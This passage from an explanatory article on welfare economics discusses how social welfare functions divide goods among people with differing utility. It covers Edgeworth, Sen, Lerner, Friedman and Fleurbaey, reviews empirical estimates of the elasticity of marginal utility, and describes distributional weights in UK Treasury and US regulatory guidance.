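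Edgeworth also wrote that if the assumption of concavity failed badly enough, even equally capable people might not all receive equal means. Hosoya makes the same point about like people nearly a century and a half later.

He thought the inequality would shrink in a famine. If having nothing brings infinite pain, then as the total falls, avoiding that pain comes to matter more than differences in capacity. Suppose Ann's utility is 2√c − 1/c and Bob's is √c − 1/c. Maximising the Bentham function gives Ann about 7 units and Bob 3 when there are ten to divide, but 0.52 and 0.48 when there is only one.

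Edgeworth applied the same reasoning to work. Those who tire less easily should do so much more work that they end up more tired than the others. Suppose ten hours of work are needed, and h hours cause Ann h²/4 units of fatigue and Bob h². Ann should then work eight hours and Bob two, which leaves Ann with 16 units of fatigue and Bob with 4. Under Edgeworth's scheme, then, the most capable people simply have an easier life only if their capacity is for pleasure alone.

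The argument is valid, but it depends on comparing units of pleasure between people. Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as equal for everyone. His evidence that capacities differ was much weaker. He relied on the claim that capacity for pleasure rises with a being's place in "the scale of evolution", and expected better methods of measurement to make this precise later. The socialist William Thompson had attributed differences in capacity to education. Edgeworth thought nobody could maintain this objection given what was known about heredity.

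### Sen's weak equity axiom

Amartya Sen objected to the conclusion even if the measurements are right. Suppose that Bob gets half as much utility as Ann from any amount of goods because he is disabled. He is already worse off than Ann when they have equal shares, and maximising the Bentham function makes him even worse off by moving goods from him to Ann, who gets more from them.

In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), Sen proposed the weak equity axiom to rule this out. If one person would have lower welfare than another at every level of income, the best division of a fixed total must give the first person more income. In the example, Bob must get more than five units. The Bentham function gives him two and the Nash function gives him five, so both violate the axiom.

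The Rawls function satisfies it. If Bob had no more goods than Ann, he would be worse off, so moving a little from her to him would raise the lower utility. The power family with p = −1 satisfies it in this example but not always. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 + c and Bob's is 9 + c/2. Ann is better off than Bob whenever they have the same amount of goods. But when ten units are split equally between them, a small transfer from Bob to Ann still raises W₋₁, because she gains twice as much utility from each unit.

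The axiom is weak because it requires only that Bob get more than Ann, however small the difference. If his utility were a hundredth of Ann's at every level, say √c/100 against √c, the Rawls function would give him all but a thousandth of a unit. Compared with equal shares, Ann would lose 2.2 units of utility so that Bob could gain 0.009. Giving Bob 5.1 units would be enough to satisfy the axiom. But it still requires him to get more than half however little good this does, so anyone who cares enough about total utility will reject it.

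Utility may also be the wrong thing to look at. A disabled person with a cheerful temperament may be as happy as anyone else, and then the axiom requires no extra help. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, by 1979 Sen seems to have given up hope of a satisfactory rule based on utilities alone. He argued instead that society should be concerned with people's capabilities, what they are able to do and be. People differ in how well they can turn goods into such opportunities, often through no fault of their own.

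### Lerner's argument from ignorance

The economist Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that a planner who maximises total satisfaction should still divide income equally, because nobody knows who has which capacity for satisfaction. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant".

Suppose the planner knows that one person has the utility function 2√c and the other has √c, but considers either assignment equally likely. If Ann gets a units and Bob gets b, the expected sum is

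½(2√a + √b) + ½(√a + 2√b) = 1.5√a + 1.5√b,

which is highest at equal shares. The planner's ignorance makes Ann and Bob alike in expectation, since each of them has an expected utility function of 1.5√c. The earlier argument for like people then applies.

Concavity matters because it makes a wrong guess about who has the greater capacity lower the total by more than a right guess raises it. Equal shares produce a total of 6.71 either way. Giving Ann 8 units and Bob 2 raises the total by 0.36 if she has the greater capacity, but lowers it by 1.05 if he does. Without concavity, not knowing who has the greater capacity is no reason to divide equally. If the two functions were 2c² and c², the expected total would be 75 for equal shares and 150 if one person got everything, even though the planner would not know which person to choose.

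Strictly, only the average of the two functions has to be concave. If one person's utility is 4√c and the other's is c²/100, the second function curves upwards, but the average is concave up to ten units and beyond. Equal shares are therefore best for a planner who does not know which function belongs to whom.

Weak evidence about who has the greater capacity hardly raises the expected total. Suppose the planner is 60% sure that it is Ann. The best split then gives Ann about 5.7 units and Bob 4.3, which raises the expected total by only 0.2% over equal shares. Unless such evidence is cheap to collect, equal shares are the better policy.

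### Friedman's pleasure machines

In *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, a review of Lerner's book, Milton Friedman (1947) first shows how to do without probabilities that come from ignorance. He assumes instead that income is statistically unrelated to the capacity to enjoy it, so if we group people by capacity, average income is the same in every group. People within a group are alike in having the same utility function, so equal incomes within each group produce the highest total utility. Since the groups have equal averages, everyone in society then gets the same income.

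Friedman then objects to what the argument would imply if we could measure people's capacities. He says that talk about capacity is empty unless we could, at least in principle, measure each person's. Suppose someone invents a way to do this and discovers a hundred Americans who are enormously more efficient "pleasure machines" than anyone else. Maximising total utility might require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. With square-root utility, this would happen if they got only a hundred times as much utility as that person from any given income. Friedman asks whether Lerner would accept this, and concludes that equality is a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction.

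This objection applies to the Bentham function, not to Lerner's reasoning about ignorance. A planner who used the Nash function would give the pleasure machines the same income as everyone else if their utility differed only by a multiple, and one who used the Rawls function would give them less. But the objection shows that Lerner's case for equality holds only as long as the planner can't tell who the pleasure machines are.

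### Sen's extension of Lerner's result

*On Ignorance and Equal Distribution* (Sen 1973) extends Lerner's argument beyond the sum of utilities. *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart 2021) sets out the general version, in which W only has to be increasing, symmetric and concave.

The proof for two people is short. If the person with function u₁ gets a and the person with u₂ gets b, welfare is F(a, b) = W(u₁(a), u₂(b)). If the functions belong to the other person in each case, it is F(b, a). When u₁, u₂ and W are all concave and W is increasing, F is concave too, so

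½F(a, b) + ½F(b, a) ≤ F(½(a + b), ½(a + b)),

and the right-hand side is welfare under equal shares.

All three functions favour equal shares in the example when the planner doesn't know who is who:

| | Bentham | Nash | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for Ann and 2 for Bob, if Ann has the greater capacity | 7.07 | 8 | 1.41 |
| 8 for Ann and 2 for Bob, if Bob has the greater capacity | 5.66 | 8 | 2.83 |
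| Average of these two cases | 6.36 | 8 | 2.12 |
| 5 each, in either case | 6.71 | 10 | 2.24 |

The planner who would have given Ann 8 units and the planner who would have given her 2 now agree, because they disagreed about how to use information that neither of them still has.

Critics objected to the step from not knowing the probabilities to treating them as equal. J. de V. Graaff wrote in 1957 that "from absolute ignorance we can derive nothing but absolute ignorance", and I. M. D. Little had made the same complaint in 1950. Sen's second theorem does not use probabilities. It shows that if anyone might have any of the utility functions, equal shares give the highest guaranteed level of welfare. In the table, equal shares guarantee a total of 6.71, while the unequal split guarantees only 5.66. This result holds even if W is only quasi-concave.

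But choosing the best guarantee is an extremely cautious rule. Stewart gives an example in which following it means giving up a huge benefit in 99 cases out of 100 because the outcome in the remaining case is very slightly worse.

Stewart therefore examines planners who admit every possible probability instead of choosing one. Suppose a planner who adds utilities has $100 to divide between two people, one with utility x and the other with utility √x, but doesn't know which is which. Equal shares produce a total of 57.07. Giving one person $99.75 and the other $0.25 produces 100.25 if the larger share goes to the person with utility x, and 10.24 if it goes to the other. Comparing the lowest expected totals favours equal shares, while comparing the highest rules them out. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under some probability, and so allows both divisions. Little and Graaff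 were wrong to say that nothing follows from complete ignorance, but what follows depends on how the planner deals with uncertainty.

### When people rank goods differently

Ann and Bob have so far differed only in how much they get from a single good. With several goods, they may also disagree about which bundles are better. In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) study transfers from a person who has at least as much of every good as the receiver, and more of some. These transfers keep the total of each good fixed and leave the giver with at least as much of each as the receiver. A planner can approve such transfers and also respect the Pareto principle if everyone has the same preferences, but the two requirements conflict if preferences differ even slightly.

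An example shows how. Suppose Ann thinks an apple is worth two pears, and Bob thinks a pear is worth two apples. Ann ranks bundles by 2 × apples + pears, and Bob by apples + 2 × pears. Compare four allocations:

| | Ann's apples and pears | Bob's apples and pears | Ann's index | Bob's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 13 | 10 |
| B | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 5 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 10 | 13 |
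| D | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 12 | 9 |

In A, Ann has more apples than Bob and as many pears. Giving him two apples leads to B, so B must be at least as good as A. Both people prefer C to B. In C, Bob has the larger bundle, and giving Ann two pears leads to D, so D must be at least as good as C. But both people prefer A to D. Welfare would therefore have to be higher in A than in A.

The problem arises for a planner who ranks allocations with different totals, since A and B each contain 4 apples and 10 pears, while C and D each contain 10 apples and 4 pears. It does not come from comparing Ann's utility with Bob's, because the indices only describe each person's own ranking. Both transfers give Ann and Bob identical bundles, so a rule that always approves of putting unlike people in like states can conflict with what everyone prefers.

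There are several ways to avoid this conflict. Bosmans and colleagues apply their transfer principle only to people with the same preferences. Fleurbaey and Trannoy keep the Pareto principle and look for a ranking that reflects a weaker form of the egalitarian idea. They relate it to no-domination, the criterion that nobody should have a smaller bundle than anybody else. This is weaker than requiring that nobody prefer another person's bundle to their own.

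### Rescaling utilities at the poverty line

When there is only one good, transfers from rich to poor do not conflict with the Pareto principle. But they may still lower the sum of utilities if people's utility functions differ. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) try to solve this problem in *Fair Utilitarianism* for people who differ in risk aversion.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities don't fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale. One common solution, relative utilitarianism, assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then adds up the results. Another assigns 1 to the poverty line instead of the best option. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose giving everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line.

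If everyone is averse to risk, each person's utility function is steeper below the line than at it, and flatter above it. Extra consumption therefore adds more utility for anyone below the line than for anyone above it. Any transfer from someone above the line to someone below it raises the sum of utilities, provided neither person crosses the line.

For example, suppose the poverty line is 4 units, Ann's choices between gambles fit √c, and Bob's fit the fourth root of c, so he is more averse to risk. Ann has 5 units and Bob has 3. If she gives him one unit, both end up at the line.

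| Scale | Sum before the transfer | Sum after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for nothing, 1 for ten units | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| 0 for nothing, 1 at the poverty line | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Level of 0 and slope of 1 at the poverty line | −0.17 | 0 |

Only the third scale favours the transfer. On that scale, the Bentham function gives Bob, the more cautious person, the larger share when goods are scarce and the smaller share when they are plentiful. With six units, which are too few to bring both people up to the line, Bob gets about 3.2 and Ann 2.8. With ten units, Ann gets about 5.2 and Bob 4.8. In general, everyone reaches the line if there is enough for all to do so, and otherwise nobody rises above it.

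On this scale, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one can lower the sum. If Ann has 9 units and Bob has 8, both are above the line, and a small transfer from her to him lowers the sum because his utility function flattens faster than hers.

Fleurbaey and Zuber also defend their scale by arguing that risk aversion is a burden. Their scale assigns lower utility to the more risk-averse of two people at every level of consumption except the poverty line. The two older scales can assign that person higher utility even in poverty, which Fleurbaey and Zuber find hard to justify.

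These reasons for choosing a scale are about fairness and do not show how much anyone enjoys what they have. The functions 2√c and √c imply the same choices between gambles, so rescaling them at a common poverty line makes them identical. Ann and Bob then get 5 units each, and Bob receives nothing extra for his disability.

A planner could try to allow for Bob's disability, but who gets more depends on the method. Bob needs 16 units to be as well off as Ann is with 4. Suppose the planner sets Bob's poverty line at 16 and gives each person's function the same slope, per unit of goods, at that person's own line. Ann then gets 2 units and Bob gets 8. If the planner instead uses one poverty line for both and counts each of Bob's units as a quarter of a unit of consumption, Ann gets 8 and Bob gets 2.

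## Evidence on the shape of utility

The arguments so far have assumed a shape for people's utility functions. Economists have tried to measure this shape for income. They usually summarise it with the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. This is the measure of curvature in Kaplow's formula. Utility is concave in income if the elasticity is never negative.

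At an elasticity of 1, utility is the logarithm of income, and doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Above 1, the value falls faster. The last column of the table applies if the same function also describes choices between gambles.

| Elasticity | Value of an extra dollar after income doubles | Certain income worth as much as an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 |
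|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $75,000 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 71% | $72,900 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | $70,700 |
| 1.5 | 35% | $68,600 |
| 2 | 25% | $66,700 |
| 10 | 0.1% | $54,000 |

When a transfer leaks, the size of the elasticity determines how much waste is worth accepting under the Bentham function.

### Ratings of life satisfaction

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six surveys that asked people about their happiness or life satisfaction. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and the analysis used about 212,000 observations of people aged 30 to 55. The researchers put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and found the elasticity that best fitted how answers rose with household income, adjusting for sex, age, education, marital status and employment.

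The six estimates range from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). Cheerful people may earn more, which would distort comparisons between people. But the German and British surveys followed the same people for years, and comparing each person with themselves over time gave a similar curve.

This method measures how people judge their lives, without using gambles. It assumes that the effect of income adds to the effects of everything else in a person's life, and that each step on the rating scale stands for the same amount of utility. The second assumption is doubtful because the scale has an upper limit. When people in an experiment rated the length of noises from 1 to 7, equal increases in length raised their ratings by less as the noises got longer. On a scale with no upper limit, their ratings were roughly proportional to length. If people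 rate happiness in the same way, their answers will make utility look more concave than it is.

Layard and colleagues tested whether each point on the satisfaction scale stands for the same amount of utility, using an idea close to Edgeworth's, that the smallest change a person can notice should count equally everywhere. People's answers in the German survey varied from year to year for no recorded reason, and they varied less among happier people. If the real ups and downs are equally large for everyone, a point near the top of the scale must stand for more utility than a point near the bottom. Stretching the top of the scale accordingly lowers the elasticity only to 1.24. The correction is small because income has little effect on where people place themselves on the scale. In the German data, income must rise about fourfold to raise satisfaction by one point.

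The estimate is least informative about the very poor and the very rich. Layard and colleagues excluded the 5% of people with the lowest incomes for their characteristics and the 5% with the highest, because they suspected errors or temporary changes in income.

### Happiness from moment to moment

In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness among working adults in the United States rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000 a year. That corresponds to an elasticity of 1. He had prompted 33,391 people on their phones to report how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. His result conflicts with a well-known 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who analysed more than 450,000 American survey responses and reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year, which suggested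 that utility flattens completely.

The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* that the 2010 study's questions could be used to identify unhappy people, but not to distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. The study used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had smiled a lot. People with high incomes already averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, which left little room for higher scores.

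The plateau did appear in the phone data, but only among the least happy. At the 15th percentile of happiness within each income group, happiness rises by 1.90 points per unit of log income up to $100,000. Above that it rises by 0.34, which is too little to distinguish from zero. At the 85th percentile, happiness rises faster above $100,000 than below it. Taken literally, this slightly violates concavity, because the value of an extra dollar would jump at $100,000 before falling again. But the researchers chose $100,000 as the breakpoint in advance, so the data do not show that the change happens exactly there.

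Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that these figures do not show how a person's happiness changes when their income changes. The least happy people at $50,000 and at $150,000 are different people, and the analysis does not adjust for other differences between them. Money can solve some people's problems but not others', so a general rise in incomes could also change who is among the least happy. The bends at $100,000 may therefore not appear in any individual's utility function.

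Income had little effect on happiness at any level. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The small effect matters when a planner has to choose between raising incomes and, say, treating pain. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache. The small effect does not weaken the argument for sharing a fixed total income equally, which depends on how the value of extra income changes as income rises, not on how large that value is.

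### Choices under risk and over time

Estimates from choices between gambles vary much more. Layard and colleagues cite a study of game-show contestants that put the elasticity close to zero and a study of insurance buyers that put it above 10. Explaining the high average return on shares would require an elasticity of 30 or more. Someone with an elasticity of 10 would rather have $54,001 for certain than an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. It is hard to believe that most people who buy insurance are that averse to risk.

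In 2000 Matthew Rabin showed that concave utility cannot be the main reason for caution about small bets. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If concave utility is the reason, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Few people are that cautious, so something else, such as a particular dislike of losses, must explain many refusals of small bets. An elasticity estimated from small bets is therefore a poor guide to how much an extra dollar improves a person's life. Even an elasticity estimated from large bets describes von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, which may not measure welfare.

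Most published estimates of how sharply utility curves come from data on saving. People whose utility is strongly curved want steady consumption, so they postpone little of their spending when interest rates rise. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 2, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate makes a person's consumption grow half a percentage point faster. These estimates measure curvature on the scale on which utility adds up over the years of a person's life. People who don't respond to interest rates because they can't borrow look, in the data, like people with sharply curved utility. Habits can also bias the estimates, since the method assumes that enjoyment in one year doesn't depend on consumption in earlier years.

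A smaller group of studies estimates the curvature of utility from how demand for food responds to income and price. Riskless choices between bundles of goods do not by themselves determine this curvature, so the studies have to assume that a person's enjoyment of food does not depend on what else they have.

The largest pooled analysis covers 1,711 estimates from 158 American and British studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The average elasticity is 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. The individual estimates vary far more widely than this interval. Among those based on saving, 14% are negative, which would make utility convex, and 26% are above 5. The average is 1.7 for studies of saving and 1.2 for studies of consumer demand. It is 1.9 for older studies and 1.1 for those since 2000. Neither difference is statistically significant after controlling for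 the studies' other features.

### The latest British review

In June 2026 Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, assessed the evidence for the UK Treasury. Their main British estimates are:

| Source | Elasticity | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | People's ratings of their own lives |
| Total consumption and interest rates | 1.58 | Choices between spending now and later |
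| Insurance | 2.19 | Choices under risk |
| Income tax schedule | 1.52 | Political choices about who should pay |

The last estimate assumes that lawmakers want every taxpayer to lose the same amount of utility. The elasticity then equals ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − a), where m is the tax rate on the last pound earned and a is the average rate. For someone with a marginal rate of 30% and an average rate of 20%, the elasticity is about 1.6. If everyone pays the same percentage of their income, it is 1.

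Real tax schedules also depend on the need for revenue, incentives to work and political bargaining. Even if lawmakers aimed at equal sacrifice, the figure would reflect their beliefs about how quickly extra income loses value, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Pooling these methods gives an elasticity of about 1.5, but Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25. They describe this as a deliberate choice, not the result of any one method. They give less weight to private saving and insurance than to tax schedules, life satisfaction and expert opinion. In their own survey, the median answer was 1 among all respondents and 1.4 among experts.

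Hammitt (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that analysts have to choose weights by judgement, because there is no objective way to compare well-being between people and every method of estimating the elasticity needs strong assumptions that its users do not always recognise. The evidence still narrows that judgement. The surveys of life satisfaction and the averages for the other methods all point to concave utility, although they use different scales. The results differ mainly in how concave utility is.

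### Losses

Utility that is concave on average can still be convex over some ranges. The best-known evidence for this comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In one of their experiments, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. But when the amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble.

Prospect theory explains this with a value function of gains and losses from a reference point, usually what a person already has. The function is concave for gains and convex for losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

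If these values measured welfare, the Bentham function would favour concentrating losses. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal incomes and must give up £200 between them. Taking £100 from each has a total value of −259, while taking all £200 from Ann has a total value of −238.

The same function would also count against nearly all redistribution. Moving £100 from Ann to Bob has a value of 58 for him and −129 for her, whether she is rich or poor, because the function depends only on changes. This resembles Bentham's view that the loss itself is an evil.

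The value function may not describe lasting welfare, because people's reference points can move as they get used to a new income. In the German and British surveys, Layard and colleagues found that changes in income had no significant effect on life satisfaction once they controlled for the level of income. The convex part of the function is therefore better evidence of how people choose, and perhaps of how a loss feels at first, than of how well they live on a lower income.

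### Poverty traps

A poverty trap could make utility convex in wealth even if it is concave in consumption. Suppose a household with at least ten units of livestock can consume 9 units of goods a year, while one with less can consume only 4, and utility is the square root of consumption. Two households have eight units of livestock each. If a charity has two units to give, splitting them leaves both households in poverty, with a total utility of 4. Giving both units to one household raises the total to 5.

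*Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni and colleagues, 2022) tested for such a threshold in rural Bangladesh, using a randomised programme that gave livestock to very poor households. It followed 6,000 households for 11 years. Those whose assets rose above a certain level then accumulated more and moved into better work, while those still below it fell back towards poverty.

This bears on welfare more directly than prospect theory does, because it concerns what people later own and do. But it doesn't show that an extra meal or dollar of spending is worth more to the better-off. It is also unclear how common such traps are. Aart Kraay and David McKenzie reviewed the evidence in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (2014) and concluded that the stagnant incomes these models predict are rare.

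### Weights in official guidance

Some governments have turned the elasticity into weights for cost-benefit analysis. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing public projects, gives the formula

weight = (median income of the population ÷ median income of the group)^1.3.

For people on half the median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so a gain of £1,000 to them counts as £2,460. If a project brings them that gain but costs people on the median income £1,500, its unweighted net loss of £500 becomes a weighted net gain of £960. Analysts who use weights must first adjust household incomes for household size and make-up, and must show both the weighted and unweighted results.

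This weight is suited to small changes in income. If the project instead doubled the poorer group's income, the value of each extra pound would fall as their income rose, and the average weight over the whole gain would be about 1.54. The formula is also less reliable at extreme incomes. At a tenth of the median income the weight is 20, but this assumes the elasticity is still 1.3 at incomes that the life-satisfaction estimates largely left out.

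The Treasury has used a different elasticity for future generations, whom it expects to be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets it at 1.0. Before any other discounting, an extra pound for someone twice as rich is therefore worth 50p if they live in the future but 41p if they live now. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both purposes to simplify the guidance, though they accept that the two kinds of inequality differ. That would lower the weight for people on half the median income to 2.38. The Treasury decides whether to adopt the change, and its formal response is in HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

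In 2023 the White House budget office introduced the same kind of formula in a revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. The formula used an elasticity of 1.4, so people on half the median income had a weight of 2.64. Agencies were allowed to use weights but not required to. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which has no such formula. Advocates have continued to press for weights, including in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).
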